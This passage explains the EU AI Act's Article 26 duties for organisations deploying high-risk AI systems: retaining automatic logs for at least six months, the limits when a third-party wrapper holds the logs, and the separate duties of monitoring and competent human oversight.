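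The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This applies only to logs under their control, and a company that calls a model through someone else's wrapper may control very little of what the wrapper records.

Article 26 separately requires these organisations to monitor the system and to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. A company could therefore meet its logging duty even if nobody read the logs, but it would still have to monitor the system in some way. Neither article specifies how many outputs a person has to read.
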